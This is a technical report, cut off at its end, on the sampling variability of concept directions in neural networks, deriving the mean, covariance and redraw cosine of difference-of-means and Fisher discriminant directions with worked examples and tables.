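# Sampling variability of linear discriminant directions and of concept probes in neural networks

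## What a concept direction is and what it means to redraw its samples

A concept direction is a vector that stands for a human concept, such as "striped" or "sarcastic", inside a neural network. An analyst computes it from examples that show the concept and others for comparison. Researchers use such vectors to test whether a network represents a concept, to measure how much the concept affects the network's output, and sometimes to change that output. The vector depends on which examples were sampled, so an analyst who had collected thirty other photographs of striped things would have computed a somewhat different one. Estimating the size of that difference is a problem in sampling theory. The simplest of the linear methods for computing these vectors dates from the 1930s.

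### From examples to a direction

A neural network processes an input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers. The activation of an input is that list at one chosen layer, treated as a vector with p coordinates. In an image network, the output of a layer is often a grid with several channels at each position, which the analyst flattens into one long vector. A 28 by 28 grid with 512 channels gives p = 401,408. Language models produce a separate vector for each token (a word or a piece of one), so the analyst must pick one or combine them. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the vector at the last token as a summary of the whole sentence.

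Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced the method with the example of stripes. The analyst gathers photographs of striped objects (the concept set) and random photographs (the reference set). The network turns each photograph into an activation, and a linear classifier learns to tell the two groups apart. The classifier separates them with a flat boundary, or hyperplane, in the p-dimensional space. The concept direction is the vector perpendicular to that boundary, pointing towards the striped side. Kim and colleagues called it a concept activation vector (CAV) and used it to test, for instance, whether stripes make a network more likely to answer "zebra".

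Some of their concept sets held only 30 images from a search engine. Such small sets are typical because somebody has to find or label the concept examples, while random references take almost no effort to collect. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, report an average of about 50 examples per concept in Broden, a widely used collection of labelled images. The classifiers don't always separate concept examples from random references cleanly, and typically get 80 to 95% of examples right, according to Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) in *Explaining Explainability*.

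### Fisher's criterion

The statistician Ronald Fisher posed the underlying problem in *The use of multiple measurements in taxonomic problems* (1936). He had four measurements on each of 50 irises per species, and he asked which weighted sum of the four would make the difference between two species' means largest relative to the standard deviation within a species. Mardia (2023), in *Fisher's Pioneering work on Discriminant Analysis and its Impact on AI*, points out that Fisher set up this problem without assuming any distribution for the measurements. He brought in the normal distribution only later, to calculate error rates. The same question applies outside botany, and Fisher (1938), in *The Statistical Utilization of Multiple Measurements*, already listed the two sexes among the classes one might want to tell apart.

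Translated to activations, let δ be the mean of the concept population minus the mean of the reference population, and let Σ be the within-class covariance, which both populations share for now. Projecting every activation onto a vector a gives two groups of numbers whose means differ by aᵀδ and whose variance is aᵀΣa. Fisher's criterion, squared, is the ratio

J(a) = (aᵀδ)² / (aᵀΣa).

To maximise it, let R be the symmetric square root of Σ, so that RR = Σ, and put b = Ra. Then aᵀδ = bᵀR⁻¹δ and aᵀΣa = bᵀb. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

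(bᵀR⁻¹δ)² ≤ (bᵀb)(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ),

so J(a) can never exceed Δ² = δᵀΣ⁻¹δ. It reaches that bound only when b is a multiple of R⁻¹δ, which means that a is a multiple of

β = Σ⁻¹δ.

Δ is the Mahalanobis distance, the distance between the two means in units of within-class spread. Multiplying δ by Σ⁻¹ turns it away from coordinates that are noisy within each class. For example, if δ = (1, 1) and the two coordinates are uncorrelated with variances 1 and 9, the line between the means gives J = 4/10 = 0.4. Fisher's solution, β = (1, 1/9), gives J = 1.11 and points about 39 degrees away from δ.

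Doubling a leaves J(a) unchanged, so the criterion determines the direction of a but not its length. This matters when measuring variability.

### Four estimators

In practice nobody knows δ or Σ. The analyst has n₁ concept examples and n₀ reference examples, n in total, and computes a direction from them in one of several ways:

- The difference of means is d = x̄₁ − x̄₀, the average concept activation minus the average reference activation.
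- The Fisher direction is S⁻¹d, where S is the within-class covariance estimated from the same examples. It requires S to have an inverse, which is impossible when p exceeds n − 2.
- The linear support vector machine (SVM) chooses a weight vector w and an offset to minimise the sum of two costs: one for the squared length of w, and one for examples that lie on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. The direction is w.
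- Logistic regression models the log-odds that an activation x belongs to the concept set as an offset plus wᵀx, and chooses the values that make the observed labels most probable. Most software adds a penalty on the length of w, which is again the direction.

All four are used, though not equally. Wenkmann and Garreau report that the original software of Kim and colleagues defaults to a linear SVM. Their own work concentrates on logistic regression. The difference of means is a common choice for steering language models.

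Each method has its own target direction, the one it would return with unlimited data from the same two populations. The target is δ for the difference of means and β for the Fisher direction. The targets of the SVM and logistic regression may differ from both. Two methods can therefore return different directions from the same examples even without sampling error, so variability is only meaningful for one method at a time.

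### What changes between draws

In *Concept Activation Vectors*, Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) treat the CAV as a random vector. Because it is computed from random inputs, it has a mean and a covariance. The covariance depends on which samples the analyst redraws.

Usually only the reference set is redrawn. Kim and colleagues warned that even a random set of images in place of the concept set yields a vector, and they guarded against meaningless vectors by repeating the training, typically 500 times, with new random references each time. Nicolson and colleagues likewise train 30 CAVs per concept, using one concept set and 30 reference sets. This procedure is easy to run, but it measures only part of the sampling error. If the 30 striped photographs happen to contain too many shirts, all 500 vectors lean towards shirts, and they may agree closely with one another even though they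 all miss the direction for stripes.

Redrawing only the references can miss most of the variance. The variance of an average is inversely proportional to the number of examples in it. With 30 concept examples, 300 references and equal spread in both classes, redrawing only the references captures (1/300) / (1/30 + 1/300), or one eleventh, of the variance in the difference of means. Redrawing both sets captures all of it. This report covers both procedures, and it matters throughout which one an experiment used.

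Software that fits an SVM or a logistic regression by small random steps may also produce a slightly different direction for each random seed, whereas the difference of means and the Fisher direction are computed from formulas that have no seed. Wenkmann and Garreau varied the starting seed on a small network that predicts income from census data, and found that the variability curves for different seeds were nearly the same. The choice of optimiser changed the amount of variability, but not how it shrank as references were added. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), an evaluation suite, holds the seed constant and changes only the subset of 24 labelled examples per concept between runs.

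Retraining the network itself is a more drastic change, because the coordinates of the activation space take on new meanings. A direction from the old network has no obvious counterpart in the new one, so an analyst learns very little by comparing directions from the two networks coordinate by coordinate.

Rewording the definition of a set changes the populations being compared, and so the target direction, while redrawing the set changes only the samples. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, took ten language models and computed differences of means between prompts that announce a test and prompts that read like ordinary use. With the wording fixed, directions from separate halves of the items had a cosine of 0.9995. Directions from different wordings had a cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. The first figure is inflated because Noël placed identical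 task text on both sides of the contrast, so much of the variation between items cancels in the subtraction. On another researcher's contrast sets, which had more varied items, the halves had a cosine of 0.931. No number of extra items will make the directions from two wordings converge, because their targets differ.

### Measuring the change

The total variance of an estimated direction ŵ is the trace of its covariance matrix, which is the sum of the variances of its p coordinates. It equals the average squared distance between ŵ and its mean. Wenkmann and Garreau use this measure, which is zero exactly when ŵ never changes.

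The cosine between the estimated direction ŵ and the target direction w* is ŵᵀw* / (‖ŵ‖‖w*‖). It equals 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The redraw cosine is the average cosine between two directions that the same method computes from independent samples of the same size. The target is unknown, so only the redraw cosine can be measured directly.

A two-dimensional example shows how much these measures can differ. Suppose the target points along (1, 0) and each of four estimators returns one of two vectors with equal probability.

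| Estimator | Possible results | Total variance | Average cosine to target | Redraw cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 1) or (4, −1) | 1 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| B | (40, 10) or (40, −10) | 100 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| C | (0.4, 0.4) or (0.4, −0.4) | 0.16 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| D | (3, 0) or (5, 0) | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

B is A in different units, so its total variance is a hundred times larger but its directions are identical. C has the smallest total variance in the table but by far the largest errors in direction, because its vectors are so short that a small error turns them by 45 degrees. D has the same total variance as A, but its direction never changes.

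Real methods also produce vectors of different lengths. Schnoor and colleagues compare the difference of means with FastCAV, which takes the vector from the average of all examples to the average of the concept examples. When the two sets are equally large, FastCAV returns exactly half the difference of means, so it has a quarter of the total variance but is no more stable as a direction. Wenkmann and Garreau found that a stronger penalty on the weights of a logistic regression lowers the total variance. A stronger penalty also shortens the vector, so the total variance alone doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from shrinkage. Dividing the total variance by the squared length of the mean vector removes the effect of the vector's scale. The result is 0.06 for A and B, and 1 for C.

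The redraw cosine depends on how close each estimate is to the target. If every estimate has cosine ρ with the target, each unit-length estimate is ρ times the target plus a perpendicular error of length √(1 − ρ²). If these errors average to zero across independent draws, the cross terms vanish and the redraw cosine is ρ². A redraw cosine of 0.81 then implies a cosine of 0.9 with the target. When all draws share an error, as they do when the concept set stays fixed, the errors don't average to zero and the redraw cosine overstates how close the estimates are to the target.

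Published figures often only approximate these quantities. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses a difference of means from 500 pairs of activations in place of the unknown target. The difference of means was recomputed on 25 random subsets of each size, and at 100 pairs its average cosine with the 500-pair vector exceeded 0.9 for most datasets. But the subsets come from the same 500 pairs, so the cosine must reach 1 at the full size, however far the 500-pair vector is from the true target. Gao and colleagues refit each direction 20 times, dropping a random 20% of the examples each time, and average the absolute cosines between the results. Any two refits share about four fifths of their examples, which should make this average higher than a true redraw cosine.

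*Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP* (2026) uses another variant, which weights the coordinates by the covariance C of the activations and compares refitted directions by w₁ᵀCw₂ / √(w₁ᵀCw₁ · w₂ᵀCw₂). This is the correlation between the scores that the two directions assign to the same inputs. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but their scores correlate at 0.98 if the two coordinates are uncorrelated and have variances 100 and 1.

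### Reading, steering and editing

Whether that disagreement matters depends on how the analyst uses the direction. An analyst who only reads a model, by scoring or ranking inputs along the direction, would get nearly the same ranking from (1, 1) as from (1, −1). Reading can still go wrong when the scores change. Wenkmann and Garreau describe practitioners who get a concept importance score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, where 0.5 means no effect.

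Steering is more sensitive to errors in the direction. It adds a multiple of the unit-length direction v to an activation while the model runs, so that h becomes h + αv. This changes the activation along every coordinate where v is nonzero, including those in which real activations hardly vary. If v has cosine 0.9 with the target direction, the step moves the activation by 0.9α along the target and by 0.44α perpendicular to it. Gao and colleagues say they want stable vectors because noisy ones make steering unreliable.

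To edit a concept out, for instance to remove a bias, an analyst subtracts from each activation its component along v. If the cosine between v and the target direction is again 0.9, a unit step along the target direction keeps 44% of its length after the edit. A good part of the concept therefore remains, and the edit also removes some information that the analyst meant to keep.

Stability alone is not enough, because a vector chosen without looking at any data would have a redraw cosine of 1. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* addresses this by reporting both how much each steering method's benefit varies across training subsets and how large that benefit is on average. A method that is useless on every subset would look excellent if judged only by how much its benefit varies.

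## The difference of two sample means

The difference of means is the easiest of the four estimators to analyse, because it only adds and subtracts independent activations. Its mean and covariance have exact formulas for any sample size and any distribution of the activations. Several methods with other names return the same direction, so the formulas apply to them too.

### Mean and covariance

Let μ₁ and μ₀ be the means of the concept and reference populations, so that δ = μ₁ − μ₀, and let Σ₁ and Σ₀ be their covariances, which may now differ. Assume that the examples are independent. The average of n₁ concept activations then has mean μ₁ and covariance Σ₁/n₁, and the average of n₀ reference activations has mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀/n₀. Subtracting one independent vector from another subtracts the means and adds the covariances, which gives

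E[d] = δ and Cov(d) = Σ₁/n₁ + Σ₀/n₀.

Schnoor and colleagues state this result as their Proposition 1. It holds at any sample size, so even with five examples in each set, the errors of d average to zero over repeated draws. If both populations have covariance Σ, the formula becomes Cov(d) = cΣ, with c = 1/n₁ + 1/n₀. The full distribution of d depends on the distribution of the activations. If the activations are normal, d is exactly normal. Otherwise, by the central limit theorem, any fixed projection of d is roughly normal once both sets are large.

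Write T₁ and T₀ for the traces of Σ₁ and Σ₀, the total spread of each population. The total variance of d is

V = T₁/n₁ + T₀/n₀.

The size of the error in d depends on direction. Along a unit vector u, the error has variance uᵀΣ₁u/n₁ + uᵀΣ₀u/n₀, so d is noisiest in the directions where the activations vary most. If one coordinate has variance 100 and another has variance 1 in both populations, the error in the first has ten times the standard deviation of the error in the second.

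The imbalance is worse when an analyst uses d to score new inputs. Schnoor and colleagues' formula for the variance of a new input's score contains, up to scaling, the trace of the product of Cov(d) and the covariance of the new activations. With a common Σ, this trace is c times the trace of Σ². The two coordinates in the example contribute 10,000c and c, so almost all of this term comes from the first.

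### Other methods that return the same direction

*Navigating Neural Space* (2022) introduced pattern-based CAVs because a classifier's weights also depend on "distractors", signals unrelated to the concept that happen to help separate the two sets. PatternCAV instead predicts the activations from the labels. If the regression has an intercept and the labels are 1 for concept and 0 for reference, the least-squares slope for each coordinate is the difference between the two averages, so PatternCAV is the difference of means.

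Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025), in *FastCAV*, were looking for speed, and their method is on average 46 times faster than training an SVM. Written as a formula, the FastCAV vector is

x̄₁ − (n₁x̄₁ + n₀x̄₀)/n = (n₀/n)d.

The factor n₀/n changes only the vector's length, and Schmalwasser and colleagues remove it by scaling the vector to length 1. They also point out that the result matches Fisher's direction when the within-class covariance is a multiple of the identity matrix, since multiplying by its inverse then leaves the direction unchanged.

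An analyst who skips the rescaling can get a misleading total variance. Suppose both populations have total spread 100 and the analyst redraws both sets. With 50 examples in each set, the raw FastCAV vector has total variance 1. With 950 references instead of 50, the total variance rises to 1.9 because n₀/n grows from 0.5 to 0.95, even though the direction has become more stable.

Ridge regression, which predicts the labels from the activations with a penalty λ on the squared length of the weights, also leads to the difference of means when the penalty is heavy. Let X hold the activations as columns and y the labels, +1 for concept and −1 for reference. In the scaling of Schnoor and colleagues, the solution without an intercept is

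w = (XXᵀ/n + λI)⁻¹Xy/√n.

For large λ, the matrix in brackets is close to λI, so w is close to Xy/(λ√n). Xy equals n₁x̄₁ − n₀x̄₀. When the two sets are the same size, this is (n/2)d, so the direction of w is close to that of d. Schnoor and colleagues substitute λ = √n, which makes the limiting vector exactly d/2.

λ must be much larger than the largest eigenvalue of XXᵀ/n, and √n may not be. For 100 activations whose overall average has length 30, that eigenvalue is at least 900, while √n is 10. The fit then shrinks the part of d that lies along the overall average far more than the rest. The two sets must also be the same size, unless the fit includes an intercept. With 50 concept examples and 950 references, Xy is 50x̄₁ − 950x̄₀, which mostly points away from the reference average and has little to do with the concept. An intercept centres the activations and turns Xy into (2n₁n₀/n)d for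 any set sizes.

The linear SVM behaves similarly. Its constant C multiplies the loss from examples on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it, so a small C acts as a heavy penalty on the weights. Carmichael and Marron (2017) proved in *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions* that the SVM direction equals the difference of means exactly, not just in the limit, when the sets are equally large and C is below a threshold. The threshold is inversely proportional to the set size and to the square of the largest distance between a concept activation and a reference activation. Below it, the margin is so wide that every example lies inside and contributes equally to the direction.

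When the sets differ in size, every example in the smaller set still receives the same weight, but the SVM can give zero weight to distant examples in the larger one. Carmichael and Marron call the result a "cropped" mean difference. In their two-dimensional illustration with 20 points per class, adding one point to one class left a small angle between the SVM direction and the mean difference.

### The cosine to the target

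Write d = δ + e, where e is the sampling error. Then

dᵀδ = |δ|² + eᵀδ and |d|² = |δ|² + 2eᵀδ + |e|².

The average of eᵀδ is zero and the average of |e|² is V. If eᵀδ is small compared with |δ|² and |e|² stays close to its average, the squared cosine between d and its target is approximately

|δ|² / (|δ|² + T₁/n₁ + T₀/n₀).

The approximation is good when the error is spread over many directions and δ doesn't lie along one of the noisiest. *Representation of High Dimension, Low Sample Size Data* gives the underlying result that a standard normal vector in p dimensions has length √p plus a fluctuation that does not grow with p, so such data lie near the surface of a sphere that expands with p. For normal errors with equal variance in every coordinate, the standard deviation of |e|² is 14% of its average at p = 100 and 1.4% at p = 10,000. If a single coordinate contributes half of V, |e|² varies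 a lot from draw to draw however large p is, and the formula gives only a rough typical value.

Bolívar Cimé, in *Topics on Statistical Methods for Data with High Dimension*, proved a limiting version for two normal populations with identity covariance. If the set sizes stay fixed and p grows while |δ|/√p approaches a constant k, the cosine converges to k/√(k² + 1/n₁ + 1/n₀), which is the formula above with T₁ = T₀ = p. The angle to the target goes to zero if |δ| grows faster than √p, and to 90 degrees if it grows more slowly. The same limits hold for the SVM under these assumptions. Bolivar-Cime and Marron (2013), in *Comparison of binary discrimination methods for high dimension low sample size data*, obtained related results for a common diagonal covariance.

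When the analyst redraws both sets, the redraw cosine is the square of the cosine to the target, so it is also about |δ|²/(|δ|² + V).

An average can be stable without resembling the individual examples behind it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* measures this resemblance with pairs of activations, one with the desired behaviour and one without. It takes the cosine between each pair's difference and the mean difference, then averages these cosines. If this average is 0.3, and we treat a single pair as a sample of size one, the formula implies that the differences have a total spread of about ten times |δ|². The mean difference over 100 independent pairs would still have a cosine of about 0.95 with its target. Pairing the same activations differently changes the individual cosines but not the mean difference.

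### Why the number of dimensions is not the problem

The cosine depends on the set sizes and the total spread relative to |δ|², but not directly on the number of dimensions p. Adding a thousand coordinates that never vary leaves it unchanged, as does adding coordinates that increase |δ|² and the total spread by the same proportion. Adding a thousand noisy coordinates whose means don't differ between the populations lowers it. Schmalwasser and colleagues, who redrew only the references, found an average cosine of 0.73 for a network with 1.9 million dimensions per layer and 0.60 for one with 282,000.

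Rescaling all the activations by the same factor has no effect either, but rescaling the coordinates separately does. In a layer with 1,000 coordinates of variance 1 and one of variance 1,000, the last coordinate accounts for half of the total variance. Dividing it by its standard deviation would nearly halve V, but it would also change δ, so the analyst would be estimating a different target.

### The limit set by the concept examples

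Adding references makes the direction more stable, but it reduces only the second term of V. The total variance over redraws of both sets therefore cannot fall below T₁/n₁, however many references the analyst collects.

The table shows the results for 50 concept examples, with T₁ = T₀ = 100 and |δ|² = 4. The last column gives the redraw cosine when the analyst keeps a typical concept set and redraws only the references.

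| References | Total variance | Cosine to target | Redraw cosine, both sets | Redraw cosine, references only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.00 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 3.00 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| 500 | 2.20 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| 5,000 | 2.02 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| No limit | 2.00 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

Schnoor and colleagues describe equal set sizes as typical in practice, but with 50 concept examples, the total variance is almost twice as high with 50 references as with 500. Beyond the first few hundred references, adding concept examples reduces the variance far more than adding references. A hundred examples in each set give a total variance of 2, the same as 50 concept examples with unlimited references.

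The last column rises to 1 while the cosine to the target stays at 0.82, because the error of the fixed concept set counts as signal. The redraw cosine becomes approximately

(|δ|² + T₁/n₁) / (|δ|² + T₁/n₁ + T₀/n₀).

If δ is zero, meaning there is no concept to find, this cosine is still 0.5 for sets of equal size and spread. Schmalwasser and colleagues report averages of 0.60 to 0.83 for eight networks, with 60 images in each set, which seem less reassuring given that baseline. With equal spreads, a cosine of r when only the references change corresponds to 2r − 1 when both sets change, so their range becomes roughly 0.2 to 0.66. This range would be somewhat higher if the concept images vary less than the random ones.

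Wenkmann and Garreau derive the total variance for a fixed concept set, T₀/n₀, and correctly conclude that doubling the references halves it. In the table's example, however, going from 500 to 1,000 references lowers the total variance from sampling both sets by less than 5%. In an appendix, they also vary the number of concept examples and find that the directions become more stable as the concept sets grow, for images, tabular data, text and a vision-language model.

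### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose the analyst can afford n examples in total and every example costs the same. Minimising T₁/n₁ + T₀/n₀ subject to n₁ + n₀ = n means equalising the benefit of one more example in either set, which requires T₁/n₁² = T₀/n₀². Hence

n₁ : n₀ = √T₁ : √T₀,

and the smallest possible total variance is (√T₁ + √T₀)²/n. The set with more spread should be larger, but only in proportion to the square root of its spread.

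For example, if the concept photographs have total spread 25 and the random ones 100, the best division of 150 examples is 50 concept photographs and 100 random ones, which gives V = 1.5. An equal split gives V = 1.67, only 11% higher. V under an equal split is never more than twice the minimum, so a rough guess at the spreads is good enough.

A concept example usually costs much more than a reference. If it costs k times as much, the same calculation gives n₁ : n₀ = √T₁ : √(kT₀). With equal spreads, the best ratio is five references per concept example at k = 25, and only ten at k = 100. With five, the total variance is 20% above the limit T₁/n₁.

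## Mean, covariance and bias of the estimated Fisher direction

The Fisher direction, β̂ = S⁻¹d, is the difference of means d multiplied by the inverse of an estimated covariance matrix S. Errors in both d and S affect β̂, and inverting S magnifies the errors in S. If the activations in both classes are normal with the same covariance Σ, the mean and covariance of β̂ still have exact formulas. If the two covariances differ, S estimates a weighted average of them and the formulas are only approximate.

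### The distribution of the estimated covariance

To compute S, the analyst subtracts from each activation the average of its set, multiplies each deviation by its transpose, and adds up the n matrices to get W. Then S = W/ν, where ν = n − 2 is the number of degrees of freedom. Two degrees of freedom are lost because the deviations within each of the two sets must add up to zero.

W has a Wishart distribution, the multivariate version of the chi-squared distribution. This is the distribution of the sum z₁z₁ᵀ + … + z_νz_νᵀ, where the z's are independent normal vectors with mean zero and covariance Σ. In one dimension, W is the variance σ² times a chi-squared variable with ν degrees of freedom.

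W is also independent of d, because the deviations of a normal sample from its average are uncorrelated with that average, and uncorrelated jointly normal vectors are independent. Bodnar, Mazur and colleagues (2017) build their exact results on these two facts in *Discriminant analysis in small and large dimensions*. Only the normal distribution has this independence, as Bodnar, Kan and Mazur (2026) point out in *Computation of the exact density function*. For example, when a coordinate is usually zero and occasionally large, samples with a high average tend to have a high variance too.

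### The mean is too long but points the right way

Because S and d are independent, the mean of their product is the product of their means:

E[β̂] = E[S⁻¹]E[d] = νE[W⁻¹]δ.

To find E[W⁻¹], suppose first that Σ is the identity matrix. Rotating the coordinates then leaves the distribution of W unchanged, so E[W⁻¹] must be the same in every direction, which makes it a multiple of the identity. The first diagonal entry of W⁻¹ gives the multiple. Its reciprocal is the residual sum of squares from a regression of the first coordinate on the other p − 1, and this has a chi-squared distribution with ν − p + 1 degrees of freedom. The reciprocal of a chi-squared variable with k degrees of freedom has mean 1/(k − 2), so the multiple is 1/(ν − p − 1). For any other Σ, a change of coordinates gives E[W⁻¹] = Σ⁻¹/(ν − p − 1). Hence, if ν is greater than p + 1,

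E[β̂] = ν/(ν − p − 1) · β.

S is unbiased, but inverting it stretches the estimated direction on average. If an estimated variance is half its true value, its inverse is twice as large as it should be. If the estimate is one and a half times the true value, the inverse is only a third too small. When these two errors are equally likely, the estimated variance is correct on average, but its inverse is on average a third too large.

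The factor is the same for every coordinate, so the mean of β̂ points exactly along β. Scaling β̂ to length 1, as most users of concept directions do, makes the stretch irrelevant. (The average of the unit-length vectors may point slightly away from β when Σ is not a multiple of the identity, because dividing by the length interacts with uneven noise.)

The length of β̂ matters to anyone who uses β̂ as a measure of degree. Under the normal model, βᵀx plus a constant is the log-odds that the activation x shows the concept. If β̂ is twice as long as β, log-odds of 2 become 4, and a probability of 88% becomes 98%. *New estimators of discriminant coefficients as the gradient of log-odds* (Sheena and Gupta, 2004) distinguishes "discrimination", which assigns a new case to one of two groups, from "placement", which measures how close the case lies to each. Its example of placement is Altman's Z-score,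 which analysts fitted to bankrupt and surviving companies and now use to grade a firm's financial health.

### The covariance

The covariance requires the average of W⁻¹AW⁻¹ for a fixed matrix A. Umunoza Gasana, von Rosen and Singull (2022), in *Moments of the likelihood-based discriminant function*, quote the result from a textbook. With m = ν − p greater than 3 and A symmetric, it simplifies to

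E[W⁻¹AW⁻¹] = [(m − 1)Σ⁻¹AΣ⁻¹ + tr(AΣ⁻¹)Σ⁻¹] / [m(m − 1)(m − 3)].

Since W and d are independent, E[β̂β̂ᵀ] is ν² times this expression with A = E[ddᵀ] = δδᵀ + cΣ. Here Σ⁻¹AΣ⁻¹ = ββᵀ + cΣ⁻¹ and tr(AΣ⁻¹) = Δ² + cp, so

E[β̂β̂ᵀ] = ν²/[m(m − 1)(m − 3)] · {[Δ² + c(ν − 1)]Σ⁻¹ + (m − 1)ββᵀ}.

Subtracting the mean times its own transpose, ν²ββᵀ/(m − 1)², changes only the last coefficient:

Cov(β̂) = ν²/[m(m − 1)(m − 3)] · {[Δ² + c(ν − 1)]Σ⁻¹ + (m + 1)/(m − 1) · ββᵀ}.

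When ν is much larger than p, m is close to ν and the formula approaches

Cov(β̂) ≈ (1/ν)[(Δ² + cν)Σ⁻¹ + ββᵀ] = cΣ⁻¹ + (Δ²Σ⁻¹ + ββᵀ)/ν.

The term cΣ⁻¹ is the noise from estimating the means. If Σ were known, the estimate Σ⁻¹d would have exactly this covariance, because Σ⁻¹(cΣ)Σ⁻¹ = cΣ⁻¹. The rest is noise from estimating the inverse covariance, and it would remain even if δ were known. Its ββᵀ part changes only the vector's length, whereas the Δ²Σ⁻¹ part also changes its direction.

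With two sets of equal size, cν is close to 4, so the two sources contribute equally to the Σ⁻¹ term at Δ = 2. Most of the noise comes from the means when Δ is below 2 and from S when Δ is above 2. Adding references while the concept set stays fixed reduces both sources. The noise from S can go to zero, but the noise from the means levels off at Σ⁻¹/n₁.

Apart from the ββᵀ term, the covariance of β̂ is proportional to Σ⁻¹, whereas that of d is proportional to Σ. If two coordinates have variances of 100 and 1, the first is ten times as noisy as the second in d but only about a tenth as noisy in β̂. Fisher's method divides by the variance because a small but consistent difference in a low-variance coordinate is good evidence, but this division also magnifies the sampling error in that coordinate.

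The covariance is infinite when m is 3 or less (n at most p + 5), because a few draws have a nearly singular S and produce extremely long vectors. The direction has no such problem at m = 3, because a cosine can't exceed 1 however long the vector is.

### An example with 100 dimensions

With Σ = I, p = 100, 100 examples in each set and Δ = 2, the best possible direction classifies 84% of new examples correctly. Here ν = 198, m = 98 and c = 0.02. The mean of β̂ is 198/97 = 2.04 times β, so it has length 4.08, while β has length 2.

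For the covariance, the coefficient of Σ⁻¹ in the braces is 4 + 0.02 × 197 = 7.94 and the factor in front is 0.0434, so the Σ⁻¹ term gives each coordinate a variance of 0.345. These variances sum to 34.5 over the 100 coordinates, and the ββᵀ term adds 0.2, for a total variance of 34.6. The squared length of the mean is 16.7, so the average squared length of β̂ is 16.7 + 34.6 = 51.3 and the redraw cosine is roughly 16.7/51.3 = 0.32.

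The difference of means, computed from the same examples, has a redraw cosine of 0.67 and a cosine of 0.82 with its target. The comparison is fair because both methods have the same target when Σ = I. The Fisher direction is less stable because it relies on 5,050 variances and covariances estimated from 200 examples, and correcting for them adds only noise when the true covariance is the identity.

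Bodnar, Kan and Mazur give the exact distribution of an inverse Wishart matrix times a fixed vector, which shows how much multiplying by S⁻¹ turns d. When Σ = I, d turns by a random angle φ towards a random perpendicular direction, and tan²φ is the ratio of two independent chi-squared variables with p − 1 and m + 2 degrees of freedom. The average of cos²φ is therefore (m + 2)/(ν + 1), which is 100/199 in the example, so d typically turns by about 45 degrees. Before the turn, the difference of means already has a cosine of 0.82 with the target. The turn multiplies this by about 0.71, which leaves 0.58, and squaring that gives a redraw cosine of 0.33. The earlier 0.32 is slightly lower because it comes from dividing one average by another instead of averaging the cosines.

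For Σ = I, the redraw cosine of the Fisher direction is therefore approximately

Δ²/(Δ² + cp) × (m + 2)/(ν + 1).

The left factor is the redraw cosine of the difference of means, and the right factor is the loss from estimating the covariance. The table gives results from the exact distribution for other set sizes, still with p = 100 and Δ = 2.

| Examples per set | Stretch of the mean | Fisher: cosine to target | Fisher: redraw cosine | Difference of means: cosine to target | Difference of means: redraw cosine |
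|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 15.4 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 2.04 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| 250 | 1.25 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 1.05 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

With 1,000 examples per set, the Fisher direction is almost as stable as the difference of means. It needs 250 per set to be as stable as the difference of means is with 100. At 55 per set, S still has an inverse, but Fisher directions estimated from two independent samples are nearly perpendicular.

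The loss persists even when the classes are far apart. As Δ grows, the redraw cosine of the difference of means approaches 1, but the Fisher direction's approaches (m + 2)/(ν + 1), which is about 0.5 with 100 examples per set. Raising this limit to 0.9 takes about ten examples per dimension, or roughly 41,000 for a layer with 4,096 dimensions, far more than concept sets of 30 or 50 images provide.

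The loss also lowers accuracy. When Σ = I, a direction whose cosine with the target is ρ separates the two classes by ρΔ standard deviations. With 100 examples per set and the threshold halfway between the population means, the Fisher direction classifies about 72% of new examples correctly and the difference of means about 79%. Bodnar and colleagues compared the estimated rule's error rate with the best possible rate for sets of 50 to 250 examples. They found little difference at p = 10 but a large one at p = 50 and p = 75 when the sets were not much bigger than p.

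### When some coordinates barely vary

For a general Σ, the formula for the redraw cosine gives the within-class correlation between the scores that two Fisher directions assign to the same inputs, rather than the cosine between the directions. An invertible linear change of coordinates, such as a change of units, changes β̂ but leaves every score the same, so this correlation depends only on Δ, p and the set sizes. The ordinary cosine can change with the coordinates.

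Suppose that one of the 100 coordinates in the example has variance 0.01 instead of 1, and the same mean in both classes. The target and Δ do not change, but Σ⁻¹ now has an entry of 100, so the noise in this coordinate of the estimated direction has a variance of 34.5, about as much as in the other 99 together. With 100 examples per set, the redraw cosine falls from 0.33 to roughly 0.2, while the correlation between scores stays at 0.33 because the activations hardly vary along this coordinate.

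This extra noise does no harm when the direction is used only to read the model, but it matters for steering. The quiet coordinate now typically makes up about 40% of the squared length of β̂, so a unit step along the normalised vector moves that coordinate by about 0.6, or six of its standard deviations, even though it is unrelated to the concept. A step of the same length along the difference of means would hardly move it.

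### Exact distribution and tests of single coefficients

Bodnar and colleagues also give the exact distribution of any one component of β̂. For a fixed vector l, they show that lᵀβ̂ has the same distribution as

(ν/ξ) · { lᵀβ + z · √[ c(1 + (p − 1)u/(m + 2)) · lᵀΣ⁻¹l ] }.

The three random quantities are independent:

- ξ is chi-squared with m + 1 degrees of freedom.
- z is standard normal.
- u has a non-central F distribution with p − 1 and m + 2 degrees of freedom. Its non-centrality is [Δ² − (lᵀβ)²/(lᵀΣ⁻¹l)]/c.

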